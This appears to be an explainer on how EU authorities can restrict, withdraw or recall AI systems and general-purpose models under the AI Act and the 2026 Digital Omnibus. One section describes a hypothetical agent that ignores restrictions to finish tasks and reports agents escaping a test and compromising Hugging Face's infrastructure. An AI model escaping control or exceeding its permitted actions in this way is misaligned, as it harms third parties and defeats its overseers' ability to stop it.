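# EU AI Act powers to restrict, withdraw or recall AI systems and general-purpose models

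## What does the EU mean by restricting, withdrawing or recalling AI?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It lets public authorities limit the sale of an AI product, take it off the European market, or have copies already in use returned or switched off. National authorities hold these powers over most AI systems. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, holds them over the general-purpose models that many of those systems are built on and, since the summer of 2026, over many of the systems as well.

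The 2026 change came with the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the Act. It took effect on 27 July, three days after publication, according to *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), a chart from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the enforcement chapter's article on the AI Office's role in supervising AI systems is now much longer and that four new articles follow it. Explanations from before July 2026 therefore often describe rules that no longer exist.

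### A law about products

The legal scholar Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, describes the Act as product-safety legislation "at heart". It treats an AI system as a product that must be made safe, under one set of European rules, before it is sold. The Act's preamble ties it to the New Legislative Framework, the template the EU uses for rules on goods such as toys, lifts and machinery. Article 74 extends the Market Surveillance Regulation, the general EU law on product checks, to AI. "Product" in that law is read as "AI system", and "economic operator" as any of the companies and bodies with duties under the AI Act.

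Because of this ancestry, an authority acts against a system or model that is on the market. The Act does not cover research, testing and development before that point, except for tests in real-world conditions. A developer that is still training a model in its own laboratory therefore usually has nothing on the market for an authority to withdraw, however worrying the model might be. This exemption is slightly narrower for AI systems, since "putting into service" includes supply for a company's own use. The Act also excludes systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes.

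The order goes to a company or body with duties under the Act, wherever it is based. A firm in California that sells an AI system in the EU has the same duties as a firm in Munich. A provider of a general-purpose model based outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it whom the authorities can contact, unless the model is open-source and falls outside the Act's most capable class.

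Besides safety, product law aims to keep goods moving across borders. The Act's preamble bars member states from restricting the development, marketing or use of AI unless the Act explicitly authorises them to. A national order against an AI system is therefore an exception to free movement, which is why the other member states and the Commission can object to it.

The duties rise with the risk. Article 5 prohibits some practices, such as harmful manipulation and certain kinds of social scoring. "High-risk" systems are legal but must meet requirements for things such as data quality, human oversight and accuracy. The European Commission gives the examples of systems that assess whether somebody can receive a medical treatment, get a job or take out a loan. Chatbots and tools that generate images or text are subject to transparency duties, mainly to let people know that they are dealing with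 AI. Smuha notes that all other systems face no new requirements.

### Systems, models and the companies behind them

A chatbot is an AI system built on a general-purpose AI model. The system is the website or app where a person types a question and reads a reply. Article 3 of the Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. The model is the trained software that turns the question into a reply. A general-purpose model has "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products.

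*Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems*, a part of the Act's preamble reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, distinguishes AI models from AI systems. A model is a component, and it becomes a system only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. The same model that answers questions in a chatbot might also run inside a hiring tool from a second company and a tutoring app from a third. An order against the chatbot would not affect the other two products, but an order against the model might.

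A company that puts its own model into its own chatbot has two sets of duties, because the model also counts as being on the market under *Recital 97*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, have no category of their own. The European Commission expects that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and will count as an AI system, since it usually has some kind of interface.

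The Act sorts companies by what they do with the technology:

- A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Charging money for it makes no difference.
- A deployer uses an AI system in its work. A bank that answers customers with the chatbot is a deployer, while a person who asks it for a recipe at home is not.
- "Operator" is the collective word. It covers providers and deployers together with importers, distributors, product manufacturers and the European representatives of foreign providers.

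One company can hold several of these roles. The firm that makes both the model and the chatbot is the provider of both, while the firm that licenses the model for its hiring tool is the provider of that tool only.

The Act defines a class of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which have "high-impact capabilities" that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model belongs to this class once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic calculations. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also place a model in the class on its own initiative, even if the model falls below the threshold.

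Providers in this class must test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect their models against theft and attack. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists systemic risks that include help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, AI that escapes human control, large-scale manipulation of people and damage to fundamental rights.

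### Making available, withdrawal and recall

The Act takes its terms for removal from the sale of goods, and Article 3, in the version Osborne Clarke reproduces, adapts them to software. Suppose a company sells employers a subscription to a tool that ranks job applicants.

"Making available on the market" is the supply of a system or model for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. The company makes its tool available each time it opens an account for an employer, even for a free trial. The first such supply in the EU is called "placing on the market", and many of a provider's duties depend on when it happens.

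A withdrawal is any measure "aiming to prevent" a system in the supply chain from being made available. If an authority orders the hiring tool withdrawn, the company and its resellers have to stop offering it to new customers. The withdrawal doesn't cover employers who already have the tool.

A recall is any measure aimed at returning a system to the provider, or at "taking out of service or disabling" it, once it has reached deployers. For a physical device, that could mean sending it back. For the hiring tool, it would more likely mean that the company shuts down existing customers' accounts or that employers stop running their installed copies. Private users are not deployers, so the definition, read literally, does not cover a system that people use only at home.

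Article 3 does not define "restrict" or "prohibit", although the enforcement articles use both. On an ordinary reading, a prohibition keeps the tool off the market entirely, while a restriction still allows some supply. An order that let the company sell its tool for sorting applications by date, but not for scoring candidates, would plausibly be a restriction. The definitions of withdrawal and recall cover only AI systems. Article 93 uses the same words for general-purpose models without redefining them, and "recall" in particular fits a model poorly.

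### The authorities

Every member state must designate at least one market surveillance authority, a national body that checks products on the market and can order their correction or removal. This is often an existing regulator. The authority that already inspects toys or lifts normally also oversees high-risk AI in those products, and the financial supervisor normally oversees high-risk AI that banks use in their financial services.

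The Commission supervises the providers of general-purpose models, and some AI systems, through its AI Office. The Office is part of the Commission and has no separate legal standing. Under Article 3, every reference to the AI Office is a reference to the Commission. The Office has more than 125 staff, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office*, though many of them do work other than supervision. Only two of its six units, "Regulation and Compliance" and "AI Safety", have names that suggest enforcement. The others deal with subjects such as robotics, innovation policy and health.

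The European Artificial Intelligence Board (AI Board), which has one representative from each member state, advises the Commission and coordinates the national authorities. The scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports the enforcers and can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. Neither body can order a product off the market. The European Data Protection Supervisor acts as the market surveillance authority for AI that the EU's own institutions use.

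### What applies when

The Act has come into application in stages, and the Digital Omnibus on AI moved several of the later ones.

| Date | What applies from that date |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original prohibitions in Article 5 |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers over models, including fines; market surveillance of AI systems; transparency duties |
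| 2 December 2026 | Additional prohibitions on AI that generates sexual or intimate imagery of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for systems in listed areas of use, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as lifts, toys and medical devices |

For a year, then, model providers had duties that nobody could enforce. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported that the Commission became able to investigate them, order corrections and impose fines only in August 2026. Providers that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 still have until 2 August 2027 to make it comply.

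The high-risk duties are late because the technical standards that would help companies comply were not ready, and neither were the national authorities and testing arrangements, as the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) acknowledges. In December 2026, a hiring tool with poor data or no human oversight does not yet break the Act's high-risk rules. A tool already on the market when those rules begin to apply will stay exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

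Today, an authority could act against an AI system mostly for breaching the prohibitions or the transparency duties. The December 2026 additions to the prohibitions cover apps designed to "undress" people in photographs. They also cover a general image generator if such output is foreseeable and easy to reproduce and the provider has not taken adequate precautions. The prohibitions have no exemption for older products.

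### Three routes to an order

Who may issue an order depends on whether the target is a model or a system and, for a system, largely on whether the same company made both the system and its underlying model. The Commission is responsible for models. The AI Office is generally responsible for systems made by the model's own developer, such as a chatbot or a hiring tool. If another company builds a hiring tool on the same model, the national authorities are responsible for that tool. They also remain responsible for some systems regardless of who made the model, including AI in regulated products and in critical infrastructure.

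| Who acts | Against what | Under which articles of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| National market surveillance authority | AI systems on its national market, except those reserved to the AI Office | Articles 79 to 83, with the Market Surveillance Regulation |
| AI Office | AI systems from the same provider or corporate group as the underlying model, and AI systems that form or belong to a very large online platform or search engine | Articles 75 to 75d, with powers from the Market Surveillance Regulation |
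| Commission, through the AI Office | General-purpose AI models | Articles 88 to 94; the power to restrict, withdraw or recall is in Article 93 |

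## How does a national authority remove an AI system from the market?

Article 79 of the AI Act sets out the ordinary procedure. The authority must have reason to think that an AI system is dangerous, and must then find that the system breaks the Act. The company normally gets a short time to fix the problem before the authority bans the system. The main difficulty today is the need to find a breach, because many of the Act's rules do not apply until December 2027 or later, and a dangerous system may break none of the rules that already apply.

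### From suspicion to a ban

Suppose a small company sells a photo-editing app built on another firm's image model, and users find that it easily makes nude images of the people in their photos. Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has prohibited selling such an app unless the company has taken adequate precautions.

The national market surveillance authority can open a case once it has "sufficient reason" to consider that the app presents a risk. Article 79 takes the meaning of "presents a risk" from the Market Surveillance Regulation, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019). A "product presenting a risk" is one that could harm health, safety or certain other public interests more than is "reasonable and acceptable" given its intended purpose, or its normal or reasonably foreseeable use. A kitchen knife can injure people, but its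 risk is within what people expect of a knife. The authority can open a case before anyone has been harmed, because the definition covers potential harm.

For AI systems, Article 79 covers only risks to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The photo app poses such a risk because it threatens the privacy and dignity of the people in the pictures.

The authority then evaluates the app against every requirement of the Act that applies to it, including those unrelated to the original suspicion. It must pay particular attention to risks to vulnerable groups, and the company must cooperate.

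If the authority finds a breach, it must "without undue delay" order the company to correct, withdraw or recall the app. The authority sets the deadline, which can be at most 15 working days, or less if other EU law on the product has a shorter limit. The Act sets no minimum, but the company normally has a right to be heard before the order is made. Article 79 does not make clear whether the authority can insist on withdrawal when a repair would be enough. The Market Surveillance Regulation requires corrective action to be "appropriate and proportionate", which favours repair. For the photo app, that would probably mean effective filters, perhaps with sales suspended until they work.

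Although the order comes from one country, the company must correct every affected copy it has made available anywhere in the EU, so fixing an app only in Portugal does not satisfy a Portuguese order.

If the company does too little by the deadline, the authority must take "provisional measures". It can prohibit or restrict the app's supply, withdraw it or recall it, but only on its national market. The measures are provisional because other countries and the Commission can object to them within three months, or within 30 days if the system breaches one of the prohibitions in Article 5. An objection leads to the Union safeguard procedure, in which the Commission decides whether the measures were justified. If nobody objects, the measures count as justified, and authorities in the other countries must also restrict the app on their markets.

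The authority has to keep several others informed along the way:

| Stage | Whom the authority informs |
|---|---|
| It identifies a risk to fundamental rights | The national bodies that protect those rights, with which it must also cooperate |
| It orders the company to act | The company, with exact reasons and the available legal remedies; also the notified body, if an independent body of this kind certified the system |
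| It considers that the breach extends beyond its own country | The Commission and the other member states, with the results of the evaluation and the action it has ordered |
| It takes provisional measures | The company, the Commission, the other member states and the public |

The notice of provisional measures must identify the system and its supply chain, describe the risk and the alleged breach, and include the company's arguments. It must also state whether the breach is a prohibited practice, a failure to meet the high-risk requirements, a lack of transparency, or a flaw in the technical standards the company relied on.

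Some products that contain AI fall outside Article 79. For toys, lifts, medical devices and similar goods, the authority follows the procedure in the law on that product, provided it gives equivalent protection. For high-risk AI in cars, trains and aircraft, the Act leaves removal entirely to the laws on those products. The same now applies to machinery, as the list in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy shows.

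### Misclassified, compliant and badly documented systems

Three other articles adapt this procedure to cases that it fits badly.

Article 80 deals with providers that wrongly treat a system as not high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts a system in one of the listed high-risk areas, such as hiring, if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. A company might claim this exemption by saying that its tool only sorts job applications into folders, when the tool actually ranks the candidates. An authority that discovers this orders the provider to meet the high-risk requirements by a date it sets. The 15-day limit does not apply here, presumably because no company could set up risk management, data checks and documentation that quickly.

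A provider that misses the deadline faces fines, and the authority can then take provisional measures under Article 79. The provider also faces a fine if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules. Authorities can search the EU's public database of AI systems for suspicious cases.

Article 82 covers high-risk AI systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous. For example, a tool that helps hospitals decide which emergency patients to treat first might pass every required test and still put people with one rare illness at the back of the queue. The authority must consult the bodies that protect fundamental rights and then require the operator to remove the risk. The grounds are wider than in Article 79, since they include "other aspects of public interest protection". Scrutiny is also closer, because the Commission reviews every case, whether or not another country objects.

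Article 82 does not mention withdrawal or recall, and it has no rule for an operator that refuses to act. An authority would therefore have to rely on the Market Surveillance Regulation, which allows a ban or recall if a risk persists.

Article 83 covers high-risk systems that fail a formal requirement because they lack the CE marking (the provider's sign that a product meets EU requirements), a declaration of conformity, technical documentation, an entry in the EU database or a European representative. The authority first orders the provider to correct the defect. If the defect persists, the authority must take proportionate measures to restrict, prohibit, withdraw or recall the system. In principle, a company's system could be taken off the market over missing documents without any evidence that it is dangerous.

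Article 20 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to act without waiting for an authority. A provider with reason to think that its system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and tell its distributors and, where relevant, its customers. If the system presents a risk, the provider must also investigate the cause and inform the authority. The maker of the photo app has no such duty because the app is not high-risk, but the company breaks Article 5 as long as it keeps selling the app.

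### Orders based on danger alone

The Market Surveillance Regulation, the general law on product checks, may give authorities another way to act against an AI system that breaks no rules. Article 16 requires them to take measures if a product either breaks the applicable rules or "is liable to compromise the health or safety of users".

The authority first orders the company to act, as under Article 79. The company might have to stop selling the product, recall it, make it inoperable, add warnings or meet certain conditions before selling it again. The authority can require warnings or conditions only when the product is dangerous in particular circumstances or to particular people, as a companion chatbot might be to children. If the company does not act, or the danger remains, the authority must restrict, ban, withdraw or recall the product and inform the public.

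Article 19 covers products that present a "serious risk", meaning that the likelihood and severity of the harm, taken together, call for rapid intervention, even if the effects would appear only later. The authority must prohibit such a product, or withdraw or recall it where nothing else would remove the risk. It must base the decision on a risk assessment, and it cannot treat a risk as serious merely because a safer product exists. If the risk crosses borders, the authority must immediately alert the Commission through the EU's rapid alert system for dangerous products. As a last resort, it can order a website to remove content about the product and, if the website refuses, require internet companies to restrict access to the site.

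A provider would argue that an authority cannot use these two articles against an AI system that breaks no rule of the AI Act and is not high-risk. The Market Surveillance Regulation does not apply where more specific rules have the same objective, and the AI Act has specific rules for dangerous systems. Its Article 79 requires a breach, and its Article 82 requires a high-risk system. Using Article 16 of the Regulation against all other systems would avoid both limits.

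The authority could reply that Article 74 of the AI Act applies the whole Market Surveillance Regulation to AI systems, with no exception for these articles. It could add that Article 73 expressly requires authorities to take Article 19 measures after a serious incident, which would make no sense if Article 79 had replaced Article 19. But that requirement covers only high-risk systems.

An authority seems to have a stronger case for relying on Article 19 than on Article 16. A court could easily decide that Articles 79 and 82 displace Article 16, because they cover much the same ground. Article 19 deals with emergencies, for which Articles 79 and 82 have no special rule. Relying on Article 16 or Article 19 alone would still be legally risky.

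### What authorities can reach before December 2027

The Digital Omnibus postponed the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk AI. They contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, the requirements for those systems and the duties of the companies involved. Article 79 already applies, but an authority evaluating a system under it can find breaches only of rules that apply too.

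The prohibitions in Article 5 give authorities their firmest ground. Besides manipulation, social scoring and the undressing of people in photographs, they cover:

- software that infers the emotions of employees or pupils, except for medical or safety reasons
- tools that build databases of faces by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras
- tools that predict whether someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits
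- tools that use a person's face or other biometric data to deduce characteristics such as race, religion or sexual orientation.

Some of these cases would be simple, because the prohibited function is the whole purpose of the product. The photo app would be harder if its maker intended it for holiday snaps, because the dispute would then be about whether the company's safeguards were adequate. The preamble to the Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), gives examples of safeguards such as training a model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the forbidden output. To prove a breach, the authority would need to show that ordinary users can get such pictures repeatedly, not just that one user defeated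 the filters with great effort.

The transparency duties in Article 50 also apply, including the requirement that generated images, sound and text carry a machine-readable mark. Generative systems that were on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December to add it. An authority can easily prove that the mark is missing, and it can use Article 16 of the Market Surveillance Regulation if it sees a breach but no risk. A missing mark is a weak basis for removal, though, because the authority would lose its ground for a ban as soon as the company added one, even if it had started with the mark because it suspected a more serious danger.

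Little else in the Act helps an authority remove an AI system from the market. Article 4 requires providers and deployers to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but poor staff training is a weak reason to recall software. The separate laws on products such as toys and medical devices are more useful, and they apply now whether or not the product contains AI.

Articles 80, 82 and 83 have formally applied since August 2026, but they have almost nothing to apply to. Article 80 is the clearest example. It covers systems that a provider has classified as not high-risk under Article 6(3), but the classification rules in Article 6 do not apply to the listed uses until December 2027. Until then, no rule makes those systems high-risk, so a provider cannot wrongly exclude them from that category.

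Article 82 is less clear-cut because it refers to "a high-risk AI system" that complies with the Act. An authority could argue that the list of high-risk uses in Annex III is already law, that hiring tools are on it, and that these tools comply with the Act because no high-risk requirements bind them yet. On this reading, Article 82 would give authorities more power now than later, since they could order changes to any dangerous system on the list without proving a breach.

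The argument probably fails. The heading of Annex III refers back to Article 6(2), so a system becomes high-risk through Article 6 and not through the list alone. Article 111 is another obstacle because, read literally, it exempts operators of older high-risk systems from everything in the Act except the prohibitions. A court would also hesitate to give authorities power over the same systems for which legislators had just postponed the rules.

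Article 83 has a similar problem. The duties on CE marking, declarations of conformity and registration are in a later section of the chapter, which the Omnibus did not postpone. But they concern high-risk systems, and no system counts as high-risk until Article 6 applies. The provider's duty under Article 20 to correct or withdraw a system is in one of the postponed sections, so it does not apply yet either.

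If a hiring tool systematically rejects women, for example, an authority could open an evaluation today because discrimination threatens a fundamental right, but it would most likely find no breach of the AI Act. The authority could use Article 16 of the Market Surveillance Regulation only if the tool also endangered users' health or safety. Article 19 might apply, since its definition of risk includes other public interests protected by the applicable law, but the authority would have to show that the risk was serious. Equality and data protection laws still bind the employer, but they do not empower an authority to remove the tool from the market under the AI Act.

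### A dangerous agent that breaks no rule

Most of this gap will close for hiring tools in December 2027, but not for some other products. Imagine an AI agent that answers email, pays bills, runs programs and controls home devices. The company that sells it to households and businesses built it on another firm's model, so the national authority is responsible. The agent tells people it is an AI, and the company does not intend it for any high-risk use. However, it sometimes ignores restrictions in order to finish a task.

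*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) gives examples of what such an agent could do: sell off an investment portfolio, erase a file system, or cause a physical accident through a household device. It also describes a real case from July 2026, in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents broke out of an internal test and reached the open internet. About 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Article 79 would have been of no use because the agents were being tested and were not on sale. The question here is what an authority could do about a commercial product with the same tendencies.

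The authority would first look for a prohibited practice. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* singles out the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities as particularly relevant to agents. This agent manipulates nobody, and the prohibitions in Article 5 do not mention breaking into servers or deleting files. The agent also satisfies the transparency rules. The authority could open an evaluation under Article 79, but it would find no breach to base an order on.

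Articles 20, 80, 82 and 83 do not apply to the agent either, because it is not high-risk, and this will still be true after December 2027. Its maker does not have to give it a stop button, since the Act requires one only for high-risk systems.

Researchers disagree about whether the Act's lack of a separate category for agents is a flaw. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes it as a deliberate choice to regulate AI systems by what they do, not how they are built. In a policy brief, CERNAI (2026), at the University of Pavia, objects that categories designed for products cannot describe agents, because the severity of the harm depends partly on the agent's own actions. The example supports this objection, because the high-risk list sorts most systems by their intended purpose, which the provider sets before the sale, while this agent's danger comes from actions that nobody intended. The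 Commission must review the list every year and could propose adding some agents, but any addition would still have to describe a use, and "general assistant" covers nearly everything.

### Does general product safety law fill the gap?

The General Product Safety Regulation covers consumer products, except food and a few other categories, and requires companies to sell only safe ones. The AI Act's preamble, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, calls it "a safety net" for AI that is not high-risk. But that passage is about AI related to products and does not say whether a program sold on its own counts as a product.

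The EU General Product Safety Regulation covers "any item" that consumers are likely to use, a definition broad enough to include software, though it does not mention software by name. The European Commission includes apps, chatbots and "low-risk" AI products in its *Guidelines on the application of the EU general product safety legislative framework* (2025), and standalone software in its *EU General Product Safety Regulation Frequently asked questions (FAQ)*. Neither document is binding. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) calls the inclusion of pure software "questionable" given how the regulation came about. Bertuzzi (2024), in *AI sector has another EU law to think about*, warned that the courts might need years to settle the matter.

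Even if the Commission is right, the regulation protects only the health and safety of consumers. It does not cover an agent that is sold only to businesses and that consumers are unlikely to use. The Commission includes mental health, and gives depression, anxiety and poor sleep as examples of harm that a product's design should not cause. The regulation may therefore be better suited to a companion chatbot that makes its users ill than to an agent that damages computers.

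For the household agent, the answer depends on the harm:

| What the agent does | Articles 16 and 19 of the Market Surveillance Regulation | General Product Safety Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Injures someone through a device in the home | Probably covered, if these articles apply without a breach of the AI Act | Covered, if software counts as a product |
| Empties a bank account or erases files | Doubtful. Health and safety are not at stake, though property and personal data are fundamental rights | Not covered, unless someone's health also suffers |
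| Breaks into another company's servers | Article 19 at most, since Article 16 protects only the product's users | Not covered, unless the attack endangers consumers' health or safety |

Where general product safety law applies, it also makes up for the absence of Article 20 by requiring manufacturers to take corrective measures when a product turns out to be dangerous and to report the danger.

A provider could also object that the authority is relying on the wrong law. General product safety law applies only where no specific EU rules with the same objective regulate a product's safety, according to the text in EdLaw's *Subject matter, scope and definitions*. Its market surveillance chapter also does not cover products that are subject to specific requirements under the EU's harmonised product laws. The agent's maker might argue that the AI Act is such a law and that its transparency duties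 are such requirements. If a court agreed, the authority could not use that chapter and would have to use the Market Surveillance Regulation instead. Article 16 would then be easier to defend, because the AI Act has no rule of its own on the physical safety of an agent like this. An authority could probably stop an agent that injures people at home, though it might have to argue in court about which law allowed it.

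However, a national authority has no dependable power, now or after 2027, to remove the agent for stealing money, causing data loss or attacking other companies. The lack of legal power may not be the main problem. Perez used two language models to analyse 1,213 incidents of harm from AI and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80 percent of them. In cases involving agents where a stop was possible but absent, the obstacle was mostly technical, because nobody had the means to halt the agent. An authority would face the same obstacle even with a perfect legal basis.

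## When does the AI Office act instead of national authorities?

National authorities were responsible for the household agent only because its maker had built it on another firm's model. If the model's developer had sold the agent, the AI Office would have been responsible instead, and no national authority could have ordered the developer to withdraw it.

The AI Office and national authorities enforce the same rules, so the AI Office must also rely mostly on the prohibitions and the transparency duties until December 2027. Its procedure is different, though, and the wording is unclear about whether it can order a recall without first sending the company its preliminary findings.

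### The systems it supervises

Article 75(1), in the version that the European Parliament and Council adopted in 2026, makes the AI Office "exclusively competent" for two groups of AI systems.

One group of AI systems that the AI Office supervises consists of those built on a general-purpose model from the same provider, or from another provider in the same undertaking. In EU law, an undertaking is an economic unit that can include several companies, so a lab cannot change its supervisor by moving its chatbot into a subsidiary. The provider's size makes no difference, so the AI Office also supervises a ten-person start-up that trains its own general-purpose model and sells a chatbot based on it.

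National authorities keep four kinds of system from this group:

- AI related to products with their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, toys and cars
- high-risk AI for critical infrastructure, such as road traffic and the supply of water or electricity
- systems provided by police forces, border authorities or, for high-risk uses in their financial services, banks and other financial institutions
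- high-risk AI for the administration of justice, such as tools that help judges research the law.

The exception for the police covers only systems that a police force itself provides. If a lab sells the police a tool based on the lab's own model, the AI Office supervises the lab. The exception for justice does not cover AI meant to influence elections, although the Act's list of high-risk uses puts the two under the same heading.

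The other group consists of AI systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine. The Commission designates platforms and search engines as very large under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services, once they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock on Google* (Rijo, 2026) gives Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and Google Search as examples. The AI Office covers these systems regardless of who made the underlying model, and even if they don't use a general-purpose model. The four exceptions do not apply to this group, so the Act, read literally, puts even AI related to a medical device under the AI Office if a search engine of this size incorporates it.

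According to the Omnibus's preamble, reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, the assessment of AI in these services is supposed to start with the risk assessments and audits that the Digital Services Act already requires. The AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act. The Commission enforces both laws, but it may use information obtained under one to enforce the other only if the company agrees.

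### Four examples

The AI Office's exclusive competence always covers the provider of such a system. It covers a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same undertaking, so two authorities can be responsible for the same chatbot.

| Example | Who is responsible | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A lab's own chatbot | AI Office | The lab made both the system and the model |
| A start-up's tutoring app, built on the lab's model | National authority | Two unrelated companies made the system and the model |
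| A medical device that contains AI | National authority, even if the lab made the device | Medical devices have their own EU safety law |
| A hospital that uses the lab's chatbot to draft letters | National authority for the hospital, AI Office for the lab | The hospital is only a deployer |

The start-up's supervisor would change if the lab bought the company, or if a very large platform built the tutoring app into its service.

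In the hospital's case, the national authority could act against the hospital for breaching its duties as a deployer, but it could not order the lab to fix or withdraw the chatbot, even if the lab was at fault. It would have to ask the AI Office to investigate, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will.

A similar split can occur on a platform. Suppose a very large shopping site adds another company's chatbot to its pages under that company's name. The AI Office supervises the chatbot's provider, but a national authority supervises the site, because the site is a deployer from a different undertaking. This is odd, because the reform was meant to bring the supervision of large platforms together.

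### Why the Commission asked for these powers

The original Act let the AI Office supervise AI systems whose provider had also developed the underlying model, but it did not make that power exclusive or set out a procedure for using it. In November 2025, the Commission proposed centralising oversight of these systems and extending it to AI systems in very large platforms.

One reason for giving the AI Office this role was to keep supervision coherent. The Commission already supervised general-purpose models under the AI Act and the largest platforms under the Digital Services Act. A national authority examining a lab's chatbot would have had to judge a product whose most important component, the model, was supervised by the Commission. Several member states were also late in designating their authorities, and the Commission expected to need fewer staff than the member states would have needed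 between them.

The Commission did not prepare an impact assessment, saying the amendments were "technical in nature". That is hard to accept for this part of the proposal, which determined who could take some of the world's most widely used AI products off the European market.

Member states asked whether the AI Office would be independent enough. The European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a set of slides for national delegations, answers that the Office has the powers of a market surveillance authority but is not one, so the same independence requirements do not apply. It adds that the Commission also enforces competition law without a separate agency. This settles the legal point, but the Office is part of the Commission and so is still closer to trade policy and diplomacy than a national product inspectorate is.

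The Parliament and the Council accepted the centralisation but changed its terms:

| Subject | Commission's proposal | Law as adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the system and the model | The same provider | The same provider, or providers in the same undertaking |
| Systems left to national authorities | AI related to regulated products | Also the exceptions for critical infrastructure, justice, and police, border and financial bodies |
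| The AI Office's powers | The Commission would specify them later | Articles 75a to 75d specify them |
| National authorities | A general duty to cooperate | Also advance notice of restrictions and a right to request action |

The change to the AI Office's powers matters most for a company facing an order. Agence Europe's *With its 'Digital Omnibus', Commission wants to reopen GDPR* describes a draft of 31 October 2025 that would have let the Commission use a delegated act, which it adopts itself, to give the Office the power to fine. The November proposal instead used an implementing act, on which national representatives have more say. In the end, the legislators wrote the powers and their limits into the Act and left only procedural details to the Commission.

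### From a suspicion to a decision

Suppose a lab's own chatbot, rather than the small company's photo app, readily makes nude pictures of real people. The AI Office might learn of this from a complaint, a national authority or its own tests.

Article 75a gives the Office the powers that the enforcement section of the AI Act grants to market surveillance authorities. It adds Articles 14(4) and 16(3) of the Market Surveillance Regulation, which list an authority's powers and the corrective measures it can demand. The Office can use these powers before it opens a formal investigation. To open one, it needs "reasonable grounds to suspect" a breach, and it must notify the company.

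The AI Office can ask a company for information by simple request or by formal decision. The company may ignore a simple request, but it can be fined if it gives a wrong or misleading answer. It must reply to a formal decision, and can then also be fined for an incomplete answer. The Office can order the lab to give it access to the chatbot, explain how it works and keep relevant data. For high-risk systems, the Office can also ask for training data and, under stricter conditions, source code.

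The AI Office can inspect a company remotely or on site. Its officials may enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, with help from the police if the company resists. Where national law requires a court's permission, the judge may check only that the planned measures are not arbitrary or excessive. The judge may not question whether the inspection is necessary or demand the Office's file, because only the EU's Court of Justice can review the legality of the decision. Officials can enter only premises in the EU, so for a lab whose engineers all work in California, the Office would depend on remote inspection and on what the lab hands over.

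The lab can try to end the case by offering commitments under Article 75b. For example, it might promise to block edits to photographs of real people until its filters work. If the Office accepts, it makes the promise binding and closes the case. The Office can reopen the case if the facts change materially, the lab breaks its promise, or the lab gave incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. Commitments could therefore have much the same effect as a restriction, without a finding that the lab broke the law.

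If there is no such agreement, Article 75c requires the Office to send preliminary findings that explain the suspected breach and the measures it is considering. It may also hold a structured dialogue, in which the lab can again offer commitments. If the Office still finds a breach, it must adopt a non-compliance decision and, where relevant, order the lab to take the necessary measures within a reasonable period. If it finds no grounds for such a decision, it must formally close the case.

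A non-compliance decision can come with a fine. The maximum depends on the breach:

- for a prohibited practice, such as the one in this example, €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover
- for other breaches of the Act, and for ignoring an order or a binding commitment, €15 million or 3 percent
- for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, €7.5 million or 1 percent.

The higher of the two amounts is the limit, except for smaller companies, for which it is the lower.

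A periodic penalty puts pressure on a company that is still refusing to comply, whereas a fine punishes a past breach. The Office can impose a periodic penalty to enforce an information request, an inspection, a corrective measure, a commitment or a non-compliance decision. The limit for each day is 5 percent of "average daily income or worldwide annual turnover". The sensible reading is 5 percent of an average day's turnover, because the literal wording could allow 5 percent of a whole year's turnover every day, which would bankrupt any company within weeks. A company with a turnover of €73 billion a year, or €200 million a day, would pay at most €10 million for each day of delay. Some companies could afford that for a while, but the Office can also fine them for ignoring its order.

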